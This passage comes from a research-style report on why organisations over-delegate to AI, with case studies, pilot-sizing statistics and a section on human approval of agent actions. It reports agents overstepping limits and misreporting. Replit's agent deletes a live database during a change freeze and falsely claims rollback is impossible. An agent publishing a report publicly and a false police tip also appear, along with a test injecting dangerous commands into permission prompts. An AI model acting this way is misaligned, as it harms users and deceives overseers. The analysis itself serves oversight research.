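In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. OpenAI reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. It did the work of 700 full-time agents, customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

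Klarna had tested the assistant first, partly by accident. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast, Siemiatkowski says the company wanted customers always to know when they were talking to AI, but a bug hid this in a few thousand early conversations. Klarna read the transcripts and thought the AI had done well. It then decided that the AI should satisfy customers at least as well as human agents did.

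Customer satisfaction is an imperfect measure of reliability, because a customer can be pleased with a wrong answer. The comparison may also have favored the AI, since human agents may have handled more of the complicated problems. In the same podcast, Siemiatkowski said the AI didn't resolve many complex queries well, but he answered no when the interviewer asked whether it was consistently worse than the old service in any way.

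He also compared the AI to an employee who arrives each day having forgotten everything about Klarna. This loosely frames the AI as an employee, but it seems to have made the company more careful. Klarna concluded that its manuals had to be clear enough for a stranger to follow, and improved them. Comparing an AI to a person can therefore draw attention to a weakness in the AI, if the imagined person shares it.

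In February 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that people do. Three months later, he said that Klarna had focused too much on cost and had ended up with "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). The company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

Siemiatkowski's explanation supports the view that incentives drive over-delegation, and Klarna had other incentives too. It was preparing to go public when it introduced the assistant (Customer Experience Dive, 2025), and Siemiatkowski had promised employees that their pay would reflect a share of any productivity gains from AI (Fortune, 2024). But someone who sincerely believes that AI can do every job would also replace too many people. Klarna's public statements fit both explanations, and both may be true.

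Klarna's reversal was much smaller than the headlines implied. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and that a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first". By the third quarter of 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna's humanlike assistant kept working, at least by the company's own figures, perhaps partly because its role was limited. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's documentation accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. If that was typical, Klarna may have delegated less to the AI than the figure of 700 agents suggests.

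### Invented books in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report cited two books it attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It cited one of them on five pages.

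The errors came from work most people would consider routine. According to the firm's own account in the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025), staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI system, near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They supplied the list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Asking a language model to "complete" a citation is riskier than asking it to format one, because the model may invent whatever is missing.

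Deloitte had taken much more care over a harder task, using a ChatGPT-based system to analyse computer code. It had set out the risks in a written proposal, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed after doing its own assessment. The agreement didn't cover the citations. The department's *Urgent response requested* (2025), a set of emails and letters, shows that Deloitte acknowledged it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI.

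We would expect this pattern if the team saw AI as humanlike. Analysing a government computer system is hard for a person, while tidying a list of references is easy, so a team that judged AI as it would judge a junior colleague would worry about the code and not the references. But the team might also have reasoned that a wrong footnote matters less than a wrong finding, or wanted to finish a tedious job. Deloitte doesn't say in its letter what the team expected the AI to get right.

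Deloitte's staff relied too much on the AI when they accepted its citations, whatever they expected of it, because searching for each title would have exposed the invented books. Deloitte had trained the team to check AI output against its sources. The letter says that staff reviewed the output but missed some errors. Six weeks later, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

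These two accounts suggest different causes. If a reviewer read the citations and accepted them because they looked right, the cause may have been automation bias. If nobody reviewed them properly, the team may have lacked the time or been unwilling to spend it. Neither explanation requires anyone to have seen ChatGPT as humanlike, since an invented book would look just as convincing if it came from a plain reference manager.

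Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the original contract. It maintains that the errors did not affect the report's findings.

### A coding agent that apologised

The most humanlike system in these five cases was Replit's coding agent. In July 2025, it deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

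Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin had affectionately nicknamed the agent "Replie". When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated messages saying that it had panicked and calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". These messages are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce text that reads like a confession whatever caused the deletion.

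A human contractor who is told not to change anything will usually obey. The same instruction gives much weaker protection against an AI agent that still has permission to delete data. Anyone who relied on the instruction to freeze changes may therefore have expected the agent to follow orders as a person would.

But Lemkin may not have had better protection available. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Much of the agent's authority seems to have come from how Replit had built the product, not from what Lemkin thought of "Replie".

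Lemkin made a separate mistake after the deletion by relying too much on the agent. He at first believed the claim in its output that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he later recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim. The agent's conversational manner may have contributed to his overreliance, but people also believe false error messages from ordinary software.

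After the deletion, Lemkin called the agent "a tool, with flaws like every tool". By then he had good reason to see it that way, so the description doesn't settle how human he thought it was before.

### Over-delegation without a humanlike system

Organisations also delegate too much to systems that nobody thinks of as a colleague. Ford spent years giving vehicle quality checks to automated systems and let go of experienced engineers who had done the work. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford assigned 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, to work on quality. Charles Poon, a vice president at Ford, said the company had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and giving it Ford's design requirements would produce a high-quality product.

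None of the five chatbot and agent cases contains such a plain admission that a firm overestimated AI. Yet Illingworth doesn't describe Ford's systems as having a name, a voice or a personality. Cost may also have mattered, since experienced engineers are expensive.

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to help price houses that it bought and planned to resell. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million in a single quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow published error rates for its estimates of homes' current value, but its profits depended on what the homes would sell for months later.

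The British Post Office treated figures from Horizon, its branch accounting software, as proof that people who ran its branches had taken money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the software had created false shortfalls many times. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, which put much of the burden of checking on defendants who had little access to the system.

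The Post Office had reason not to look closely at Horizon, because admitting that the system was unreliable would have cast doubt on past convictions. By 2013 its lawyers had learned that expert evidence in some trials had left out known bugs, but the Post Office kept defending the convictions for years. Automation bias might explain why it trusted Horizon at first, but doesn't explain well what it did after the warnings.

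### The cases side by side

| Case | Work delegated | Humanlike features | Reliability measured beforehand | Stated beliefs | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Answering questions about fares | Chat | None mentioned | None about the decision to use it | Cheaper than staff; nobody checked the answers |
| Commonwealth Bank | Calls handled by 45 staff | Voice, reportedly a name | Claimed drop of 2,000 calls a week | The 45 roles were unnecessary | Savings on pay; a poor forecast of calls |
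| Klarna | Two thirds of customer chats | Chat; comparison with an employee | Transcripts and customer satisfaction | AI can do every human job | Savings; a planned share sale |
| Deloitte | Completing citations, shortening a case summary | Chat | None mentioned | None about the citations | Tedious work; weak review |
| Replit | Coding, with access to live data | Chat, nickname, apologies | None mentioned | "A tool, with flaws" (said afterwards) | Missing technical safeguards |
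| Ford | Vehicle quality checks | None mentioned | None mentioned | AI and design requirements would ensure quality | Savings on experienced staff |
| Zillow | Pricing houses to buy | None | Errors in estimates of current value | Future prices were predictable enough | A race for growth |
| Post Office | Accounts used as evidence of theft | None | Bug reports had revealed faults | Horizon was reliable | Protecting past convictions |

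Of the five chatbot and agent cases, Klarna came closest to measuring how reliably its system did the company's own work before expanding its use. Klarna's system is also the one that most clearly stayed in use. This suggests that testing may protect firms, but five cases are too few to establish it.

Humanlike features are much less informative about the cause. All five systems had some, but so does almost any product built on a language model, and the failures had little else in common. Air Canada's managers could have made the same mistake if they had seen their chatbot as a search box.

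### Why a collection of failures can mislead

Suppose 1,000 firms deploy AI systems, 700 of them humanlike and 300 plain, and 5% of each kind fail. The humanlike systems produce 35 failures and the plain ones 15, so humanlike systems account for 70% of the failures even though being humanlike did not affect the failure rate. If journalists report 40% of the humanlike failures but only 10% of the plain ones, because a chatbot's apology makes a better story, humanlike systems make up about 90% of published failures.

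The best-known failures tend to make good stories. Ivanova recalls that McDonald's spent three years on an AI system for drive-through orders, which once gave a customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the deletion of Lemkin's database, but an incident database wouldn't list the coding agents that left data intact.

Reports of success are harder to find and mostly come from the companies themselves. The Commonwealth Bank, for example, credits an AI-powered messaging app with cutting call-centre waiting times by 40%, according to American Banker. That claim has had far less attention than the 45 jobs.

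Surveys give a better idea of how common regret is. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Some of the others may have losses they haven't noticed yet. Ivanova describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. A disappointing return doesn't necessarily mean a firm delegated too much, because high software costs can make a project lose money even when it makes few errors.

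A single deployment can count as both a success and a failure. Information Age lists IBM among companies that replaced staff with AI and later rehired them, in IBM's case in human resources. Illingworth reports that IBM's human-resources agent answers 94% of queries. Both reports can be true, and neither includes the share of answers that were correct.

Firms' explanations are also unreliable evidence of motive, because firms give them after the failure and to a particular audience. The Commonwealth Bank was in a dispute with a union. Deloitte was writing to officials who had to decide whether the errors were a "Significant Event" under its contract, so it had reason to describe the AI's role as minor. Siemiatkowski was announcing a recruitment drive, and "we cared too much about cost" fit that announcement.

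An executive is unlikely to say that a chatbot's friendly manner won them over, and may not know that it did. The lack of such admissions is therefore only weak evidence against the view that seeing AI as humanlike leads firms to delegate too much to it.

### Records that would identify the cause

The Deloitte correspondence shows how much internal records can add. The press first established only that some references were false. According to the department, Deloitte initially blamed poor transcription and didn't mention AI. HRD reports that the corrected version of the report named only the AI system that the department had approved, so a reader might blame the wrong one. The letters show which systems caused the errors, what the department had agreed to and what training the staff had received.

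They still leave out the evidence that would best explain the team's behaviour. The prompts would show whether staff asked the AI to find missing details. Time sheets would show how long anyone spent checking the citations. Edits to the drafts would show whether a reviewer corrected some invented references but missed others, or never looked at the references at all.

The most useful records for explaining a decision to automate are the test results the firm had beforehand, separated by type of task. If managers gave the AI a task they knew it failed at, it is worth checking whether their bonuses or budgets encouraged the decision. If they had tested only hard tasks and assumed the easy ones would go well, human projection is a more likely cause. If the AI had passed a good test and the firm still refused to use it, the firm probably delegated too little.

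Approval memos help show what managers expected, but people write them to get approval, so an accuracy figure in a memo may be meant to persuade. A forecast that somebody had to act on is more trustworthy. For example, a department that expects the AI to get 3% of invoices wrong should set money aside for those errors. If it sets aside almost nothing, it either believes the AI is nearly perfect or expects someone else to pay.

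Different records matter in the other cases. The Commonwealth Bank's weekly call counts and staffing forecast would show whether it misjudged what the bot could do or how many calls would come in. Klarna's satisfaction scores by type of query would show whether its average score hid poor service on complicated problems. For Replit, the history of permission settings would show how much of the agent's authority Lemkin had chosen to give it.

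The effect of a humanlike presentation would be easiest to see in a firm that renamed an agent, or added it to the organisational chart, without changing the software. The firm could estimate the effect if it had recorded the share of errors reviewers caught before and after the change, both in the team affected and in one where the agent's presentation stayed the same.

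## How firms test AI before they buy it

A firm buying an AI system typically hears the vendor's claims, watches a demonstration, looks at benchmark scores, runs a pilot, negotiates a contract and later decides whether to renew. A manager who overestimates the AI could discover the mistake at any of these steps, but only a pilot on the firm's own cases measures how reliably the system does the firm's work. A small pilot may not change the manager's first impression.

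### The vendor's claim

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model's training suited it only to academic writing, but Workado's users submitted marketing content. Tests found that the tool was about 53% accurate on AI-generated text that wasn't academic.

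A buyer could have found a gap that large in an afternoon by testing the detector on 20 pieces of AI-written marketing copy. It would probably have missed about nine.

The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The order gives other vendors some reason to be careful with their figures, but it came after customers had paid. It is also unclear how much evidence is enough, since the standards are still developing, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell.

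A vendor that sells a "digital worker" implies that the system can do a whole job, without saying how often it gets any part of the job right. That claim is harder for a buyer to check than a stated accuracy rate. The label also encourages buyers to compare the price with a salary, which shows them the saving but not the cost of errors.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of the delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The definition doesn't include a success rate, so both statements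 can be true. But a buyer who heard only the word "intern" might expect the system to finish most one-day assignments.

No study seems to have tested whether humanlike marketing changes which AI systems firms buy. In the closest experiment, by Wiles and colleagues, calling the AI an employee barely changed how many managers would invest in it. But those managers weren't comparing vendors or spending real money, and most favoured investing whether or not the AI was called an employee. The label might matter more to undecided buyers.

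### The demonstration

A successful demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once. An AI that gets 93% of invoices right has about a 70% chance of handling five typical ones without a mistake, and a vendor can raise that chance by choosing easy invoices.

A demonstration could especially mislead managers who see AI as humanlike. A manager who watches an agent explain a complicated pricing dispute may assume that it can also match two numbers, as a person could. But an agent's results can differ widely even between closely related tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the process of building an AI model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. A buyer who saw only the checks would badly overestimate how well the agents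 code.

In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memo M-25-22, 2025), the US Office of Management and Budget asks federal agencies to seek demonstrations that closely reflect real working conditions, where practicable. Agencies should use these to find a product's limitations as well as its capabilities. A private firm could do the same by bringing its own invoices to a demonstration, including a duplicate and one that doesn't match its purchase order. Five or ten awkward cases won't measure reliability, but they may expose a serious weakness before the firm pays for a pilot.

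A demonstration can also show how easily staff will be able to check the AI's work.

### The benchmark score

A benchmark includes far more cases than a demonstration, but they are not drawn from the buyer's own work, and the headline figure may not measure reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known measures. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An AI with a 27-hour horizon is as likely to fail a task of that length as to complete it, so the figure does not mean that a buyer can leave it alone with three days of work.

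The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR derives both figures from a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length. The invoice firm needs at least 95.25% accuracy if nobody reviews the AI's work. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach that level only for tasks of three to four minutes.

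That last figure is only an illustration, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, the tasks mostly involve software, and a curve fitted to long tasks may not describe short ones well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour, so a task that is quick for a person isn't necessarily safe to delegate to AI.

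METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed 99% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Many firms need roughly that reliability, but they can't get the figure from METR even for software work.

An average success rate can also hide which tasks an AI does reliably. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two firms could see the same average score, but the one whose work resembled the first group could delegate it safely, while the one whose work resembled the second would get only failures.

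The scores can be imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's collection contained few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in measuring how long people take to do the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' growth rate was much less sensitive to these errors, so the measure is better evidence of progress than of what a particular product can do.

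Work inside a firm is also messier than benchmark tasks. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capability, and some of the work OpenAI's staff delegated may have been impossible. Even a much smaller ratio would be a good reason for a buyer to run its own test.

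### How many cases a pilot needs

If a system fails on a share f of cases, the chance that it handles n randomly chosen cases without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. After a clean run, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI handles n test cases without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3 divided by n. After 20 clean cases, the rate could still be about 14%. The invoice firm can tolerate a failure rate of at most 4.75% without review, and it needs 62 clean cases to show that the AI meets that limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300.

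| Cases in the pilot, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that an AI with 93% reliability has a clean run | Chance that an AI with 97% reliability has a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 23% | 54% |
| 62 | 4.7% | 1% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost none | About 0.01% |

A system that is 93% reliable would lose the invoice firm money if used without review, yet it has almost a one in four chance of completing a 20-case pilot without a mistake. If the firm pilots five such systems this way, each from a different vendor, the chance that at least one makes no mistakes rises to 74%. The firm would probably buy that one, and its performance would then seem to get worse for no reason.

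Requiring 62 cases without an error can lead a firm to delegate too little. An AI that is 97% reliable would save the firm money, but it would fail this test 85% of the time. The firm needs a larger pilot that allows for some errors. It needs roughly 800 invoices to have about an 80% chance of approving the 97% system and no more than a 5% chance of approving one at the 95.25% limit.

The 800 invoices are less than 1% of the 100,000 the firm handles a year. If two clerks checked each one at $6 per check and the AI cost $0.50 an invoice, the pilot would cost about $10,000. Using the 93% system without review would lose the firm $450,000 a year. A firm that makes only 50 decisions of a given kind each year can't run a pilot like this, and should probably keep a person responsible for each decision.

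The test cases must also reflect the firm's real mix of work. Suppose the AI gets 99% of simple invoices right and 93% of complicated ones. If 70% of the firm's invoices are complicated, its overall accuracy is 94.8%, below what the firm needs, but a pilot using only simple invoices would show 99%. Workado's detector had the same problem on a larger scale, because it was trained on academic writing that didn't match what customers submitted. Drawing cases at random from the past few months avoids the problem. Sorting the results by type then shows which invoices the firm should keep with its clerks, provided there are enough cases of each type.

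Even a large pilot can give the wrong result if staff mark it badly. If they notice only 60% of the AI's errors, a system that is 93% reliable will appear to be 95.8% reliable, just above the firm's minimum. Staff are likely to miss errors when they see the AI's answer first, because of automation bias. The firm can avoid this by having people work out the correct answers without first seeing the AI's. It can also remove the assistant's name and conversational text before anyone compares the answers, so that a friendly manner can't affect the score.

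The manager who proposed the purchase shouldn't decide which cases count as errors. Someone whose bonus depends on adopting AI has a reason to excuse borderline failures or to end the pilot after a good week.

A firm might also have an AI design the test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing research evaluations is harder than drawing up a test for invoices, but someone who knows the firm's work should at least check the cases.

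### How much testing buyers do

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 62.6% of hospitals using machine learning in 2023 had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models. In 2024 the share was 70.7%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey behind these figures asked about evaluations that used data from the hospital or its health system.

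These figures are encouraging, but they are self-reported and don't show how many cases each hospital checked, or whether it did so before committing to the product. They also cover predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital, rather than systems that write text.

Hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. In 2024, 32% used it and another 25% planned to within a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% used it by 2025. If the surveys are comparable, at least a fifth of hospitals adopted it without having planned to a year earlier. They may still have tested it well, but they had little time to do so. Hospitals probably test more than most firms, because their mistakes can kill people.

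An earlier hospital product shows that organizations can buy an untested system even when nothing about it is humanlike. A large vendor of patient-record software built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bending the patient safety curve* reports that the vendor deployed it to hundreds of US hospitals without any published critical evaluation. When one health system checked the model on its own patients, it found that the model had missed 1,709 of the 2,552 people with sepsis. An alert was most likely to help patients whom the model caught and who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, but they made up only 7% of the 2,552.

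Hospitals apparently used the model because it came with software they already had, and convenience still seems to matter. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic, the leading records system, were about 17 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than hospitals using other systems, after adjusting for factors such as size and location. Their study can't show whether Epic's customers bought better AI or just found it easier to buy.

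### The contract

A contract can give the firm the right to keep testing, and the federal memo gives detailed rules for this. Agencies that run independent evaluations must use data they have defined themselves. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must then monitor them closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify.

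These rules would have exposed a claim like Workado's. But the memo sets no minimum accuracy or number of test cases, so an agency could follow it and still approve a system after 20 test cases without an error. The rules also don't show how carefully agencies apply them.

The memo also encourages agencies to reward vendors for good performance, but its list of contract terms doesn't cover who pays for the system's mistakes. A refund would barely help the invoice firm. If the system were 93% reliable and the vendor returned its $0.50 fee for every wrong invoice, refunds would average 3.5 cents an invoice, while errors would cost the firm an average of $14 an invoice.

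A larger penalty could reveal what the vendor believes about its own product. With a penalty of $50 per error, a vendor would expect to pay $0.50 per invoice if its system is 99% reliable and $3.50 if it is 93% reliable. If a vendor advertises 99% but wants several dollars more per invoice to accept the penalty, the firm should be suspicious. A cautious vendor might also charge more because it can't control the quality of the firm's data, so a high price doesn't prove that the system is less reliable than advertised. The penalty also doesn't help with errors that the firm never finds.

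### The renewal

By the time a contract comes up for renewal, the firm may have thousands of real cases to learn from, if it has monitored them. Without those records, it may judge the system by how much staff like it or how often they use it. A friendly assistant could do better on both measures than a less friendly one that makes the same number of mistakes.

The results of a firm's original pilot may no longer apply to the product. The Rundown AI reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%. Some of the increase may have come from staff choosing more suitable tasks. Even so, a firm that rejected an agent in the spring could have had good reason to test it again in the autumn.

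Updates can also make a system worse at a particular task. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before vendors deploy them, or that vendors restore the old version if the new one falls short. It also advises agencies, where practical, to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. A firm that has written down a limit such as "below 95.25% without review" will find it harder to excuse poor results from an assistant that everyone likes.

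Some AI never goes through a purchase. The federal memo exempts common commercial products that contain AI but have substantial other uses, such as word processors, so agencies don't have to run a pilot each time a spelling checker improves. But vendors also add agents to software that firms already own, and a firm that tests AI only when it signs a contract may never test those agents.

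## What over-reliance means for the oversight of AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake before anyone reads its output. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a small shop for a month. It made up payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Someone reading the accounts at the end of the month could have found the losses, but too late to prevent them.

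Agents can also take more steps than a person can easily follow. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, the longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the agent typically works for about 45 seconds at a time.

### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The invoice firm needs 95.25% of its invoices to be right if nobody reviews them. If each invoice took 50 steps, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

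Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests because they sometimes detect a failed step and retry it. Their errors may also be correlated, with most occurring in a few difficult tasks.

| Assumption about errors (1% of steps go wrong in each case) | Share of 50-step tasks with no uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and the agent repairs none | 61% |
| Errors are independent and the agent repairs half | 78% |
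| Errors are independent and the agent repairs nine in ten | 95% |
| All errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, and the agent repairs none | 90% |

In the last row, the agent gets 10% of steps wrong in the difficult tasks and none wrong in the others. The firm gets many more error-free tasks than it would if errors were independent, but a task with errors contains about five of them.

Correlated errors are more worrying when they extend across tasks. An agent that misreads one supplier's date format may misread it on every invoice from that supplier, and every copy of the agent may do the same. A team of clerks would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

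Self-correction helps only if the agent can undo the step. It can repeat a failed search but may be unable to recover a payment. Trying another way to finish the task can also cause new problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. An agent that stopped at the first obstacle would finish fewer tasks, but wouldn't have tried to publish the report.

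### Human approval has an error rate too

Many firms deal with these risks by having a person approve what the agent does. That person also makes mistakes, and the firm can measure how often. In the invoice firm with the 93% reliable AI and the $2 review, if the reviewer catches 50% of errors instead of 60%, the cost rises from $8.10 to $9.50 an invoice, and the saving over the $10 clerk falls from $1.90 to $0.50.

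A second reviewer might seem an easy solution, but how much one adds depends on whether the two work independently.

| Who reviews | Share of errors caught | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 60% | $8.10 |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 84% | $6.74 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 40% because they rely on each other | 64% | $9.54 |
| Two reviewers who both miss the same 40% | 60% | $10.10 |

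If each reviewer relaxes because the other will also look, the firm pays for two reviews but catches hardly any more errors than with one. The same can happen when both work hard but tend to miss the same errors. The flight-simulator crews described earlier were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which is a reason to doubt that two reviewers will behave independently.

Anthropic tested human approval directly by hiring 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, which asked for their permission before it took certain actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. At that rate, a $2 review in the invoice firm would prevent $1.90 of errors per invoice, so the firm would do slightly better without review.

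An automated check that uses an AI model to screen each action blocked 89% of the same commands. It let 116 through, and the testers caught six of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Adding a person to the check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These figures may make human reviewers look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic was also arguing for turning on its automated check by default, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be unusable. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and a reasonable check would have caught the commands.

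Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the complacency researchers found in cockpits, though people who approved requests without reading them may have reached their fiftieth request sooner. The study didn't vary how humanlike Claude seemed, so it can't show whether that contributed.

### How people approve agents' actions in practice

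In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe commands. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to think harder about plans, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found an error.

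Many people also stop the requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Some of these rules are broader than they look, so the people who wrote them may believe they have delegated very little. For instance, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything a program can do, including deleting files.

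People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. In the earlier Anthropic study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to switch from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

Letting Claude Code act without asking for approval isn't necessarily over-delegation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, concludes that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never liked. To tell whether they delegate too much, we would need to know how reliable the agent is on their own work.

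People overseeing agents also have an incentive to stop approving actions themselves. Among business customers, those who use the automated check instead submit about 25% more code changes. Some of them may have been more productive already, but the time saved could persuade someone to switch even if they had doubts about the agent.

What people do with Claude Code differs from what they say they want. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults, many of whom wanted AI to do most of a task while people kept oversight or the final decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants declined all of the advisers 12% of the time when they only wanted advice, and 38% of the time when the adviser would act for them. But even people who sincerely want the final say can end up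 approving requests without reading them after dozens of approvals.

### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

If a firm can't check every action beforehand, it has to find mistakes afterwards, which can take months. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out in an automated test. It reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip. The tip described seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description.

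Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Those instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. Whoever wrote them may have assumed that the model would see why a false murder tip is harmful, as almost any employee would.

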